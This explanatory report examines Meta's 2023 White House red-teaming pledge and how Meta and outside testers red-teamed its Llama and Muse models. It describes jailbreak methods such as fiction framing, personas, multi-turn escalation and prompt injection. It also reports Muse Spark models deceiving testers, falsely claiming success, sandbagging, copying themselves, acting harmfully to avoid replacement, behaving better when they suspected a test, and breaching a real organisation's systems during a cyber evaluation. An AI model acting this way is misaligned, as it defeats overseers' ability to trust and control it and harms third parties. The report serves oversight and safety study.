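# Meta's 2023 White House pledge to red-team its AI models: what was promised, tested and reported

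## What did Meta promise in July 2023, and for which models?

On 21 July 2023, Meta and six other American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, the first of which was to red-team their AI models. The other companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments have no legal force and carry no penalties. President Biden's administration presented them as a quick measure to have in place while it drafted an executive order and pressed Congress for legislation.

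Red-teaming means trying to make an AI model behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities, so that its developer can find and fix the faults. A tester might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, get a refusal, and then ask again inside an invented film script. A developer's own staff do internal red-teaming, while people outside the company do external red-teaming, whether or not the company pays them. Neither was new in 2023. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary of the commitments by the law firm WilmerHale, said many AI companies already did red-teaming.

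Unlike most of the other signatories, Meta published the weights of its finished Llama models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a model's behaviour depends on them. Many developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama, run it and change it, usually by fine-tuning, a further round of training that can strengthen the model's safety behaviour or remove it. Four days after the signing, Kahn (2023) objected in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge* that once the weights are public, Meta cannot stop anyone from removing the model's guardrails. A red-team result for an open-weight model therefore describes the version Meta released, which may not be the version someone is using.

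### The wording of the promise

The full commitments are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Under the first, companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. They also undertake to build a detailed programme of such testing for "all major public releases" of new models that fall within scope, and to do so by "drawing on independent domain experts". They promise to pay particular attention to five areas:

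- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model lowering the barriers to making, obtaining or using a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as helping someone discover or exploit a software vulnerability;
- the effects of tool use and of interaction with other systems, including any capacity to control physical equipment;
- a model's capacity to copy itself, or "self-replicate";
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

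Two commitments cover what companies must publish. The first requires them to disclose their red-teaming and safety *procedures*. The sixth requires public reports on all significant new models within scope, including the *results* of the adversarial testing that a company used to judge whether a model was fit to deploy. The one exemption is that companies need to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that they judge it responsible.

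Most people learned of the pledge from a shorter document, the fact sheet that the administration issued on the same day. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promise that both their own staff and outsiders will test the security of their AI systems "before their release", with independent experts doing part of the work. This promise is stronger than the full text in several ways. The first commitment in the full text applies red-teaming to major public releases but doesn't specify when it must happen. Testing before release is the natural reading, because the preamble mentions making products safe before introducing them to the public, and the sixth commitment's phrase about fitness for deployment makes little sense unless the tests come first. However, the full text doesn't state this requirement explicitly. It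 also gives outsiders a smaller role, since a company can "draw on" an expert for advice without letting that expert touch the model. Finally, the fact sheet refers to "their AI systems" without limiting which ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out this last difference within days, in its experts' notes on the fact sheet (CNAS, 2023).

Neither document sets a minimum number of testers or hours, a standard that a model has to meet, or a duty to hold back a model that does badly. Neither defines "independent", which might cover a contractor whom Meta hires, briefs and binds to secrecy, as well as a university laboratory that works without a contract. Kahn asked in 2023 who the experts would be, who would judge their independence and what tests they would run. O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon,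 Google, Meta, Microsoft* that nobody had the job of auditing the technology or holding the companies to account. The administration never gave anyone that job. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all the signatories on their public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and call the missing monitoring mechanism a key design flaw.

### Which models fall within scope

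How much of this binds Meta depends on the scope clause, which limits any commitment that refers to particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House explained that this meant more powerful than any model released at the time. Its examples of released models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, with none from Meta.

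Which models the pledge covers depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at roughly the level of GPT-4, and the pledge covers every stronger model that a signatory releases afterwards. If it means the day of each release, the threshold rises as the industry advances, and the pledge covers only a model that is more powerful than any already released.

The commitments do not cover Llama 2 on either reading. Meta announced the model on Tuesday 18 July 2023, according to The Verge Today's coverage of the commitments, and the companies signed that Friday. By then Llama 2 was one of the "currently released" models that a new model had to surpass to be covered. Meta did a good deal of red-teaming on Llama 2, but this cannot count as compliance because it took place before Meta made the promise. It is evidence of what the company was already doing in the summer of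 2023.

The two readings give different answers for Llama 3.1 405B, the large open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta called it competitive with GPT-4 and with two newer rivals, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its launch announcement. A model that competes with those newer rivals is very probably more capable than the GPT-4 of July 2023, so the pledge would cover it if the standard is fixed at that date. If the standard is set at the model's release, the pledge probably doesn't cover it, because the clause requires a model to surpass its rivals and Meta claimed only that this one matched them.

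The gap is wider still for Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026 as Meta's first model without open weights. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it 52 on a composite index of intelligence in *Muse Spark* (2026), behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) also judged that it trailed, based on the benchmark results published at launch. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Muse Spark scored 89.5%, against 94.3% for Gemini and just under 93% for the other two. Muse Spark is far stronger than anything on sale in July 2023, but it did not lead the industry at launch. Its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, came out in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that it too trailed the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard. However, one leaderboard cannot show which model is more powerful "overall", and the White House did not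 name a measure that could.

Both readings have some support. The list of named models suggests a fixed bar, since a reader in 2023 could check a new model against it. But the companies meant the commitments to last with no fixed end date, and "industry frontier" ordinarily refers to something that moves. If the bar does move, a company that always stays a few months behind the leaders would never have to red-team its models under the pledge, however dangerous they became, and on the rankings above that company could be Meta.

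The White House changed the clause within two months. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, among them Adobe, IBM and Palantir. Companies like these were unlikely ever to build the world's most powerful model, so the July wording would have bound them to almost nothing. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead makes the comparison with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". It also loosens the promise, because the five risk areas need attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualification absent in July.

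Whether the September wording applies to Meta is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe the White House as having modified the scope of the commitments, which suggests one text for everybody. Yet Meta had signed the July version, and the later document contains nothing about replacing it. The choice matters a great deal:

| Model | "Current" means July 2023 | "Current" means the release date | September wording, if it binds Meta |
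|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Outside | Outside | Outside: released before the pledge |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Probably covered | Probably outside | Covered, if it was Meta's strongest model so far |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Covered | Outside | Covered, if it was Meta's strongest model so far |

### What Meta has said, and whether the pledge still stands

On the day of the signing, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the commitments "an important first step" and said that technology companies should be transparent about how their systems work, in a statement published in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Kahn asked Meta that week how the promises fitted with publishing model weights. A spokesperson replied that open access lets a wide community find and fix vulnerabilities, and that Meta's own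 experts and "select external partners" had helped choose which risks Llama 2's safety testing covered.

Meta gave its fullest account of its position in October 2023, in a submission to the British government's AI Safety Summit. Meta (2023) tied the pledge to "frontier AI systems" and, when discussing the security of model weights, referred to such systems "as defined in the White House Commitments". The company evidently regarded the scope clause as a real limit, though it did not say which date the clause refers to. It also said it had joined because the commitments reflected "things that we have been building into our products for years". If so, Meta's red-teaming after July 2023 is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

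Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, observed that Meta did not appear to test its models for self-replication, one of the five areas. When the news site Transformer asked Meta about this a year after the pledge, a spokesperson conceded that the company ran no specific test for self-replication but said it did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Those capabilities could count as a precursor. In the reported reply, Meta did not argue that its models fell outside the promise, although it could have done so on one reading of the scope clause.

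After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, Nvidia said its position had not changed, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* includes neither an answer from Meta nor a statement that Meta declined to comment.

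The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, tried again that December. It wrote to all 27 signatories of a separate accord on AI and elections, including Meta, and asked companies that had signed both agreements about their White House commitments too. Twelve companies answered, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Google addressed each of the eight White House commitments. The published file of replies, which opens with an email from Amazon's Schrantz (2025), contains none from Meta, though this does not mean that Meta withdrew from its commitments.

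Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the companies' commitments. Meta has also made other promises. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 and cites them in its Frontier AI Framework, which applies to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A model would therefore not need to surpass its rivals to be covered. A later document, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, concentrates on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and does not include bias or discrimination among its catastrophic risks.

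The companies intended the pledge to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House did not specify whose regulations it meant or who would decide when this condition was met. In the same document, the administration promises to pursue bipartisan legislation, which suggests it meant federal law. If only federal law counts, neither of the two obvious candidates would end the pledge.

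One candidate is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. It requires much less than the pledge, because it does not oblige developers to use outside evaluators and its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover bias.

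The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market, and Article 55 requires them to conduct and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code gives companies one way to meet those duties. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign it, but the Act still applies to Meta. Binding law therefore now covers the core of the first commitment for models that Meta offers in Europe. It is unclear whether Meta considers the White House pledge to have lapsed as a result.

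## What testing did Meta carry out itself, and what did it report?

Meta's July 2023 paper on Llama 2 covers red-teaming in about a page. Its April 2026 safety report on Muse Spark is more than 150 pages long. Meta now publishes far more figures, but it still chooses most of the tests and grades most of the answers itself.

### Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of red-teaming exercises by more than 350 people, including Meta employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Among them were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights and creative writing. Each tester received definitions of the risk categories and a few examples, then joined a small team that focused on one kind of harm, such as human trafficking, or one method of attack, such as misspelled prompts. After each conversation with the model, the tester noted which risks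 had come up and rated their severity on a five-point scale.

Early versions often refused a direct request and then granted it when a tester asked for the same material as a song or story. Slightly later versions would call the material inappropriate but supply it anyway. Over several months, Meta repeatedly used the conversations for fine-tuning and other safety training, then had testers attack the new version.

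To track progress, the team calculated a number called γ (gamma), the average number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a violating response, meaning an answer that breaks the developer's content rules. If N testers work for T hours each and find V such prompts, then:

γ = V / (N × T)

A lower γ means a more robust model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the smallest in the family, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45. At those rates, the number of violating prompts found by ten testers working eight hours each would fall from 144 to 36.

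The model became four times harder to break only if the testers stayed equally skilled and tried equally hard. The improvement would look too small if testers got better with practice, and too large if they kept reusing tricks Meta had already trained against. Touvron and colleagues do not give the number of testers or hours behind either figure, and they report γ for only one model size. The measure also doesn't account for severity, so a bomb recipe counts the same as medical advice without a disclaimer.

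Meta also checked each new version against the prompts that had broken earlier ones, and on average the new version resisted 90% of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Meta trained its models on data from the same exercises. A model could do well by learning to refuse familiar attacks while remaining open to new ones.

The testers also tried to get the model's help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Meta reported only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It published neither the tasks nor any data, so a reader cannot tell whether the model knew little about weapons or the testers did not try very hard.

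Touvron and colleagues report that Meta delayed releasing the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. The delay is better evidence that the testing mattered than either the fall in γ or the 90% figure.

Separately, Meta put about 2,000 adversarial prompts to its own chat models and several rivals, with three people judging each answer. Llama 2 violated Meta's content standards about as often as the rivals or less often, but the team warned that those standards probably favoured Meta's own models. Meta also tested for toxic language and for differences in tone towards demographic groups. After fine-tuning, the largest model's share of toxic answers fell from 24.6% to 0.01% on one benchmark.

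### Llama 3

Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1 405B. The red team for these models consisted of experts in cybersecurity, attacks on machine-learning systems, responsible AI and harmful online content, along with specialists in particular languages and markets. Meta does not say how many people were on the team. It also does not report γ, so readers cannot use that measure to check whether Llama 3 was harder to break than Llama 2.

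The team found that long conversations produced more harmful answers than single prompts. A tester could start with a fairly harmless request and escalate. Once the model had begun to give harmful answers, it had difficulty recovering. Fictional settings, assigned personas and mixing several languages in one conversation could also lead to harmful answers. When a tester asked an early version of the model to use several tools at once, one of them for a harmful purpose, the model might run them all. Testers could also disguise a harmful search so that the model ran it, then get help with results that the model would normally have withheld.

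In Meta's tests, the 405B model complied with 10.4% of prompts designed to make it run malicious code, compared with 3.8% for the 70B model. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model processes, succeeded 21.7% of the time. In a simulated ransomware attack, both models could map a network but failed every time they tried to break into the target machine. Meta also tested spear phishing, which uses personalised messages to deceive a victim, and reported success rates of 24% for the 70B model and 14% for the 405B. Llama 3 70B both played the victim and judged whether the attack had worked, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models would fool a person.

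Meta also ran two uplift studies, experiments on whether people do a dangerous task better with a model than with other resources. For the cyber study, it recruited 62 internal volunteers, 31 experts in offensive security and 31 novices. Everyone first attempted a simulated hacking challenge with internet access, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta found no significant uplift for either group.

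The design makes that result hard to interpret. Everyone used the model second, so practice could have raised their scores or fatigue lowered them. If the second challenge was somewhat harder, that difference could have hidden a real benefit from the model. A control group that attempted both challenges without the model would have helped separate these effects. Meta also does not publish the completion rates.

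The chemical and biological study was better designed. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Each team had either no formal scientific training or a moderate amount. The control teams used only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy and the chance of avoiding detection. Meta again found no significant uplift, and it concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing such attacks.

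A study can fail to find significant uplift because the model doesn't help or because the study included too few teams to detect that it does. Meta says that it ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, which estimates how large a sample an experiment needs, and that its sample was large enough. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives neither the number of teams nor the size of any difference between them, so readers cannot work out how large a benefit the study might have missed. In describing the study, Meta also does not say whether the teams used a version that still refused dangerous requests. This matters because users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

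To test everyday content safety, Meta compared Llama 3 with other systems on its internal benchmarks. It reports that in every supported language, the 405B model, paired with a separate filter called Llama Guard, was at least as safe as two competing systems, which it labels only "Comp. 1" and "Comp. 2". Nobody outside Meta can reproduce the comparison, because the prompts are private and the competitors are unnamed.

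### Llama 4

Meta published much less about Llama 4. It launched the first models in April 2025 with a model card, a short public document on a model's uses, limits and test results, but no technical paper like those for Llama 2 and Llama 3. The card lists chemical and biological weapons, child safety and cyberattacks as critical risks and describes in general terms how Meta tested for them. Meta concludes in the card that the models do not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but it gives no scores to support this and draws no comparable conclusion about chemical and biological weapons.

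The card is also a main source for outsiders who track Meta's openness. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures one by one, cites the card for the amount and general origin of the training data. The report notes that Meta did not disclose which public datasets it used.

### Muse Spark

Meta resumed detailed reporting with Muse Spark, which it announced on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*. In another post that day, it promised safety reports that would include "where our evaluations fell short". The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which gives Meta's justification for releasing the model, is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the public got access. Meta says it tested the model before deployment and used the results in its decision to launch. A small share of users had received early versions before the public release, after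 a preliminary assessment.

The most serious finding was that Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, was "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. Under Meta's framework, a model is "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several catastrophic scenarios, such as a small group with little training making a weapon. Meta reached this conclusion partly because the model did substantially better than human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also tested the model on difficult steps in acquiring, making and delivering a weapon. The best of three unnamed open-weight models did about as well on those tests, which suggests that some of this capability was already available to download.

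Meta then added safeguards and lowered its rating to "moderate or lower". The deployed system refused 98.0% of requests in a test of dangerous biology, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta withholds the full details of its safeguards because they could help people get round them. That concern is reasonable, but without those details, refusal rates are outsiders' main evidence that the safeguards work.

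Against determined attackers, the results were mixed. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded or harmful tasks that the model completed, so lower is better:

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests (StrongREJECT v2) | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
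| Harmful tasks using tools (AgentHarm) | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Prompt injection (AgentDojo) | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

StrongREJECT v2, Meta's expanded version of a public benchmark, contains 202 harmful requests. Meta first made each request directly. If the model refused, Meta tried well-known tricks, then more elaborate prompts, and finally another AI model that adapted its attack for up to five turns. The AI attacker contributed more than any other method to the gap between Muse Spark and its two stronger rivals.

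On this test, attacks succeeded 52.0% of the time against the Meta AI assistant in its Thinking mode, compared with 44.6% against Muse Spark, the underlying model, on its own. Meta traced most of the difference to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), which had made Muse Spark more willing to comply. Testing the model alone would have missed this problem. The assistant's rate was 63% before Meta revised the prompt.

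Muse Spark's lead on cyberattack requests is less certain than the table suggests. Meta tested rival models through business accounts, which may have looser filters than the consumer products, and it used a fixed set of published attack templates. The two tests with tools were meant to anticipate future products, since the Meta AI assistant had only limited access to outside tools in April.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also complicated the results. In 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from Meta's internal ones, Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside tester, called the model's rate of evaluation awareness the highest it had seen. Meta found evidence that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous capabilities. It also concedes that a sufficiently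 sophisticated model could make its test results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

Meta chose not to test malicious fine-tuning because users had no access to the weights. It tested the assistant against its content rules across many languages and types of harm, but chose not to publish figures for those tests.

### Later Muse models

On 3 June, Meta published its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a variant of Muse Spark. Meta judged the existing safeguards adequate for this variant.

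Muse Spark 1.1 was a bigger change, because Meta opened it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, again rates the model "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. This time Meta could not rule out the same rating for cyberattacks. The new model solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, up from 65.4% for Muse Spark. Meta put the risk remaining after safeguards at "moderate or lower" in both areas.

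On StrongREJECT v2, Meta reported an attack success rate of 0.5% for the newer Muse Spark, level with GPT-5.5 and better than the 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta now gives the original Muse Spark a rate of 25.2%, down from the 44.6% it reported in April. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell, from 81.7% to 51.0%. Since both rates fell by roughly two-fifths, Meta probably changed the test. The fair comparison is therefore between 25.2% and 0.5%, which is still a very large improvement.

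During Meta's cyber evaluations, Muse Spark 1.1 reached the public internet and broke into a real organisation's systems, according to a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August, almost four weeks after the date of its evaluation report. In the letter, the senator's office questions how Meta contained the model and how it approved weaker guardrails during tests.

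Meta again released a model before its full safety report with Muse Wonder. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the model on 12 October, with immediate access for developers, and linked to a model card. The next day, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower. Meta said a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon".

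Meta also returned to open weights in 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that it trained to imitate Muse. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lists Glimmer under a licence that lets anyone modify it. The model card, reproduced in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rates chemical and biological risks as moderate or lower. Meta's reason for not testing malicious fine-tuning on Muse Spark does not apply to Glimmer, because anyone can download Glimmer's weights.

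### Coverage of the pledge's five areas

Self-replication has received the least attention. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 red-teaming sections contain no test of it. Muse Spark's loss-of-control section includes a test by Apollo Research, in which the model often copied itself to another server when strongly prompted to pursue its goal. Meta considered the method too weak to inform its risk rating. The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 has no section on loss of control.

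Testers also ran PropensityBench on Muse Spark, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. The benchmark gives a model simulated access to dangerous actions, including ways of spreading itself, and records whether it takes them. Muse Spark took them less readily than other leading models, but the benchmark tests inclination and does not establish whether a model could copy itself if it tried.

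| Area in the pledge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Conclusion without data | Chemical and biological uplift study | Chemical and biological tests | Chemical and biological tests |
| Cyber capabilities | Conclusion without data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool use and other systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-replication | No | No | Test by Apollo Research | No dedicated section |
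| Societal risks, including bias | Yes | Partly: hate speech and election content | Content tests, figures withheld | No dedicated section |

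## How much have outsiders tested Meta's models, and on whose terms?

Outsiders did some of the testing that Meta reports, including Apollo Research's test of whether Muse Spark would copy itself to another server. The pledge calls for "independent domain experts" but does not define independence. Five questions help to judge it:

- Who chose the testers? A company can pick people it expects to go easy on it.
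- Who paid them? A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism.
- Who set the questions? Testers find faults only in the areas they examine.
- What access did they have? Someone who can read a model's hidden reasoning or switch off its filters may find faults that an ordinary user would miss.
- Who controlled publication? If only the developer can publish, it can leave out bad results.

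The contractors and outside vendors who helped red-team Llama 2 had little independence, since Meta engaged them, gave them the risk categories and reported the results itself. Payment alone does not rule out independence, as companies also pay the accountants who audit them. Being free to publish a damaging result matters more to a tester's independence than being unpaid.

### The public test at DEF CON 31

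In August 2023, weeks after Meta signed the pledge, the public attacked its models and those of seven other companies at an event at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that assesses algorithms, ran it with Seed AI and the convention's AI Village. The White House's science office sponsored the event.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the models, or about eight each. The format was a "jeopardy-style" hacking contest, in which contestants choose from separate challenges and score points for each one they complete. The 21 topics included cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights. The organisers later grouped the challenges into four categories for analysis: factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity.

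The most successful attacks looked much like ordinary use, according to extracts from the organisers' report in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Asking a model to play a role or write a story often worked, as Meta's own testers had found with early versions of Llama 2. Contestants could also get a model to agree with a falsehood by posing as an authority. The organisers concluded that innocent users might do the same by accident, because people tend to share opinions and personal details with a chatbot. The models usually matched the tone of aggressive content without making it more extreme, and in a few cases they calmed the exchange.

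On some of the five questions, the event was more independent than anything else in Meta's record. Meta did not select the contestants, and the organisers published the findings. The AI industry still had some influence, because staff from Cohere and Google, which both build language models, helped write the report, and the organisers showed it to their corporate, government and civil-society partners before publication. The organisers say they carried out the analysis independently.

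However, the event reveals very little about Meta. The organisers did not label the conversations by company, so nobody can tell from the published data how often Meta's model failed. OODA Loop does not identify Meta's entry or say when the company joined. Even labelled data would have allowed only a poor comparison between companies, because some supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied whole systems with extra filters. The four categories did not include chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

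Llama 2 was already public, so if Meta supplied that model, the contest could not have informed the decision to release it. Contestants used the models through an interface that returned text, so they could not test the effects of fine-tuning.

The organisers argued that when companies test behind closed doors, the same people make the claims about a model and check them. They also argued that bias and other social harms depend on context, which a large and varied crowd can supply better than a small team, and that thousands of conversations help to separate systematic faults from rare ones. These are good reasons to hold public tests, but the organisers were not trying to certify individual products, and readers cannot tell from anonymous results whether a particular company kept a promise.

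### Outside testing of the Muse models before release

Meta gave a team from HandshakeAI access to several versions of Muse Spark and the Meta AI assistant before their release. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the team spent about 149 hours testing, a little under four weeks for one full-time person. The testers could not see the model's hidden reasoning, write the start of its answers or run automated attacks. They concentrated on sexual crimes, violent crimes, non-violent crimes, and self-harm and suicide. They tested other kinds of content only after reaching an agreed amount of coverage in those four areas.

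The team made 58 attempts to break the assistant in its Thinking mode. In each, a tester kept changing a request until the assistant complied or the tester gave up. Nine attempts succeeded, and Meta agreed that the assistant should have refused each time. An attempt took 1.62 hours on average, so the testers succeeded about once every ten hours of testing.

Meta then changed the system, and the team retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions. Only two still worked. The testers rewrote their prompts to suit the new defences, which makes this a better check than replaying old prompts, which is what Meta did with Llama 2. But Meta had just repaired the system against the types of attack the team had reported. Meta says it patched most of the successful attacks before launch. It also says HandshakeAI still saw "a few notable vulnerabilities", but does not describe them.

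The ban on automated attacks probably mattered more than the number of hours. HandshakeAI succeeded in 16% of its attempts, while Meta's own tests of the same assistant, which included an AI attacker, succeeded in 52.0%. The two exercises used different requests, so the rates are not directly comparable, but HandshakeAI could not use one of the most effective methods available to a real attacker.

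Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, ran Muse Spark on the private questions of its FORTRESS benchmark, which measures resistance to seriously harmful requests. Lower risk scores are better. Muse Spark scored 20.3 and the assistant 24.0, compared with 13.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.8 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 29.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results support Meta's finding that the assistant was easier to break than the underlying model.

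Scale wrote the questions and published the scores on its own leaderboard, but it has close ties to Meta. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, and Alexandr Wang, whom Fortune identifies as Meta's chief AI officer, came from Scale. The mediocre score in April suggests that these ties did not lead to a flattering result. In July, Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had scored 12.3 on the same benchmark, ahead of all three rivals it was compared with.

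Gray Swan, a security company, attacked Muse Spark 1.1 before its launch with a private set of prompt injections. A single attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the first Muse Spark. When Gray Swan tried 100 different attacks on each target, at least one worked 23.8% of the time, so the single-attack rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker. The same 100-attack test succeeded 9.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.8% against GPT-5.5.

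Outsiders also helped Meta test Muse Spark in chemistry and biology, where Meta considered the model most dangerous before safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed several of the benchmarks, and consultants with decades of experience in biodefence helped design experiments and interpret the results. This meets the pledge's wording about "drawing on" experts, but it gives the public less assurance than a test that the experts run and publish themselves.

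### Apollo Research and the problem of a model that suspects a test

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, tested Muse Spark on its own private scenarios and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen so far. Muse Spark's reasoning often described the scenarios as "alignment tests", mentioned Apollo by name and gave the test as a reason to behave well.

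This made Apollo's other results harder to interpret. In scenarios that gave the model a goal without pressing it to succeed at all costs, the model hid or misrepresented something in 8% of cases on average. The rate reached 30% on impossible coding tasks, where the model falsely claimed success. Apollo warned that it could not tell how much of the model's honesty was genuine and how much was a response to being tested. The rate of deception in ordinary use could therefore be higher than 8%.

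Apollo also looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. When it described how the model's performance would affect deployment, it recorded a 32% rate of underperformance, even without giving the model a goal to protect. Meta ran a similar experiment with chemical and biological questions and found a drop of about 4 percentage points under the strongest pressure, with significant effects in two of six datasets. Apollo's outside test gave a much stronger warning sign than Meta's internal one, although the two figures measure different things and Apollo made the stakes more explicit.

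Meta then compared runs in which Muse Spark's reasoning showed suspicion of a test with runs in which it didn't. The model did better in the runs that showed suspicion in all three evaluations where the difference was statistically significant. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the necessary information, it was right at least 25 percentage points more often in those runs. On a test with missing images, it invented an answer in 14% of the runs that showed suspicion and 32% of the others.

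The figure of 3 in 20 is less reassuring than it seems. Some of the 20 evaluations produced no suspicion to study, and Meta's detailed results cover only nine. In two of those nine, just three runs showed suspicion, far too few to detect an effect. Meta also acknowledges that other differences between the runs could explain the results, and that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

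Meta's argument is stronger for the chemical and biological tests that informed its launch decision. Suspicion appeared in at most 2.1% of the model's answers on any of these tests, so there is less reason to think suspicion distorted the results. Apollo's findings give more reason to doubt claims about Muse Spark's honesty and willingness to accept oversight.

The same doubt applies to Muse Spark 1.1. On a test of whether a model would do harm to avoid being replaced, Meta reported that the rate of harmful actions had fallen from 47.7% for the original model to 1.1% for the new one. The new model said it suspected a test in 75% of runs. It acted harmfully in 0.3% of those runs and 4.1% of the rest, so awareness improved the score, but even the 4.1% rate was much lower than the original model's.

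### What Irregular found, and the breach during its tests

Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities, began working with Meta on the first Muse Spark. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level tasks at least once but could not complete any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Irregular agreed with Meta that the model lacked the autonomy needed for the most serious cyberattacks.

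Muse Spark 1.1 completed one of the ten long scenarios. On shorter tasks, Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports success rates "at or above 75%", while Meta reports 67.0% with one attempt and 82.5% with 20. Neither explains the difference, which may come from how each counted attempts. Irregular concluded that the model did not "materially alter the cyber threat landscape". Meta was more cautious and could not rule out that the model would pose a "high risk" for cyberattacks without safeguards.

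The outside testers of the Muse models had more control over the questions than over publication:

| Tester | Source of the test | Notable terms of access | Where the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| HandshakeAI | Its own attacks, with four priority areas | No hidden reasoning, no automated attacks | Meta's report |
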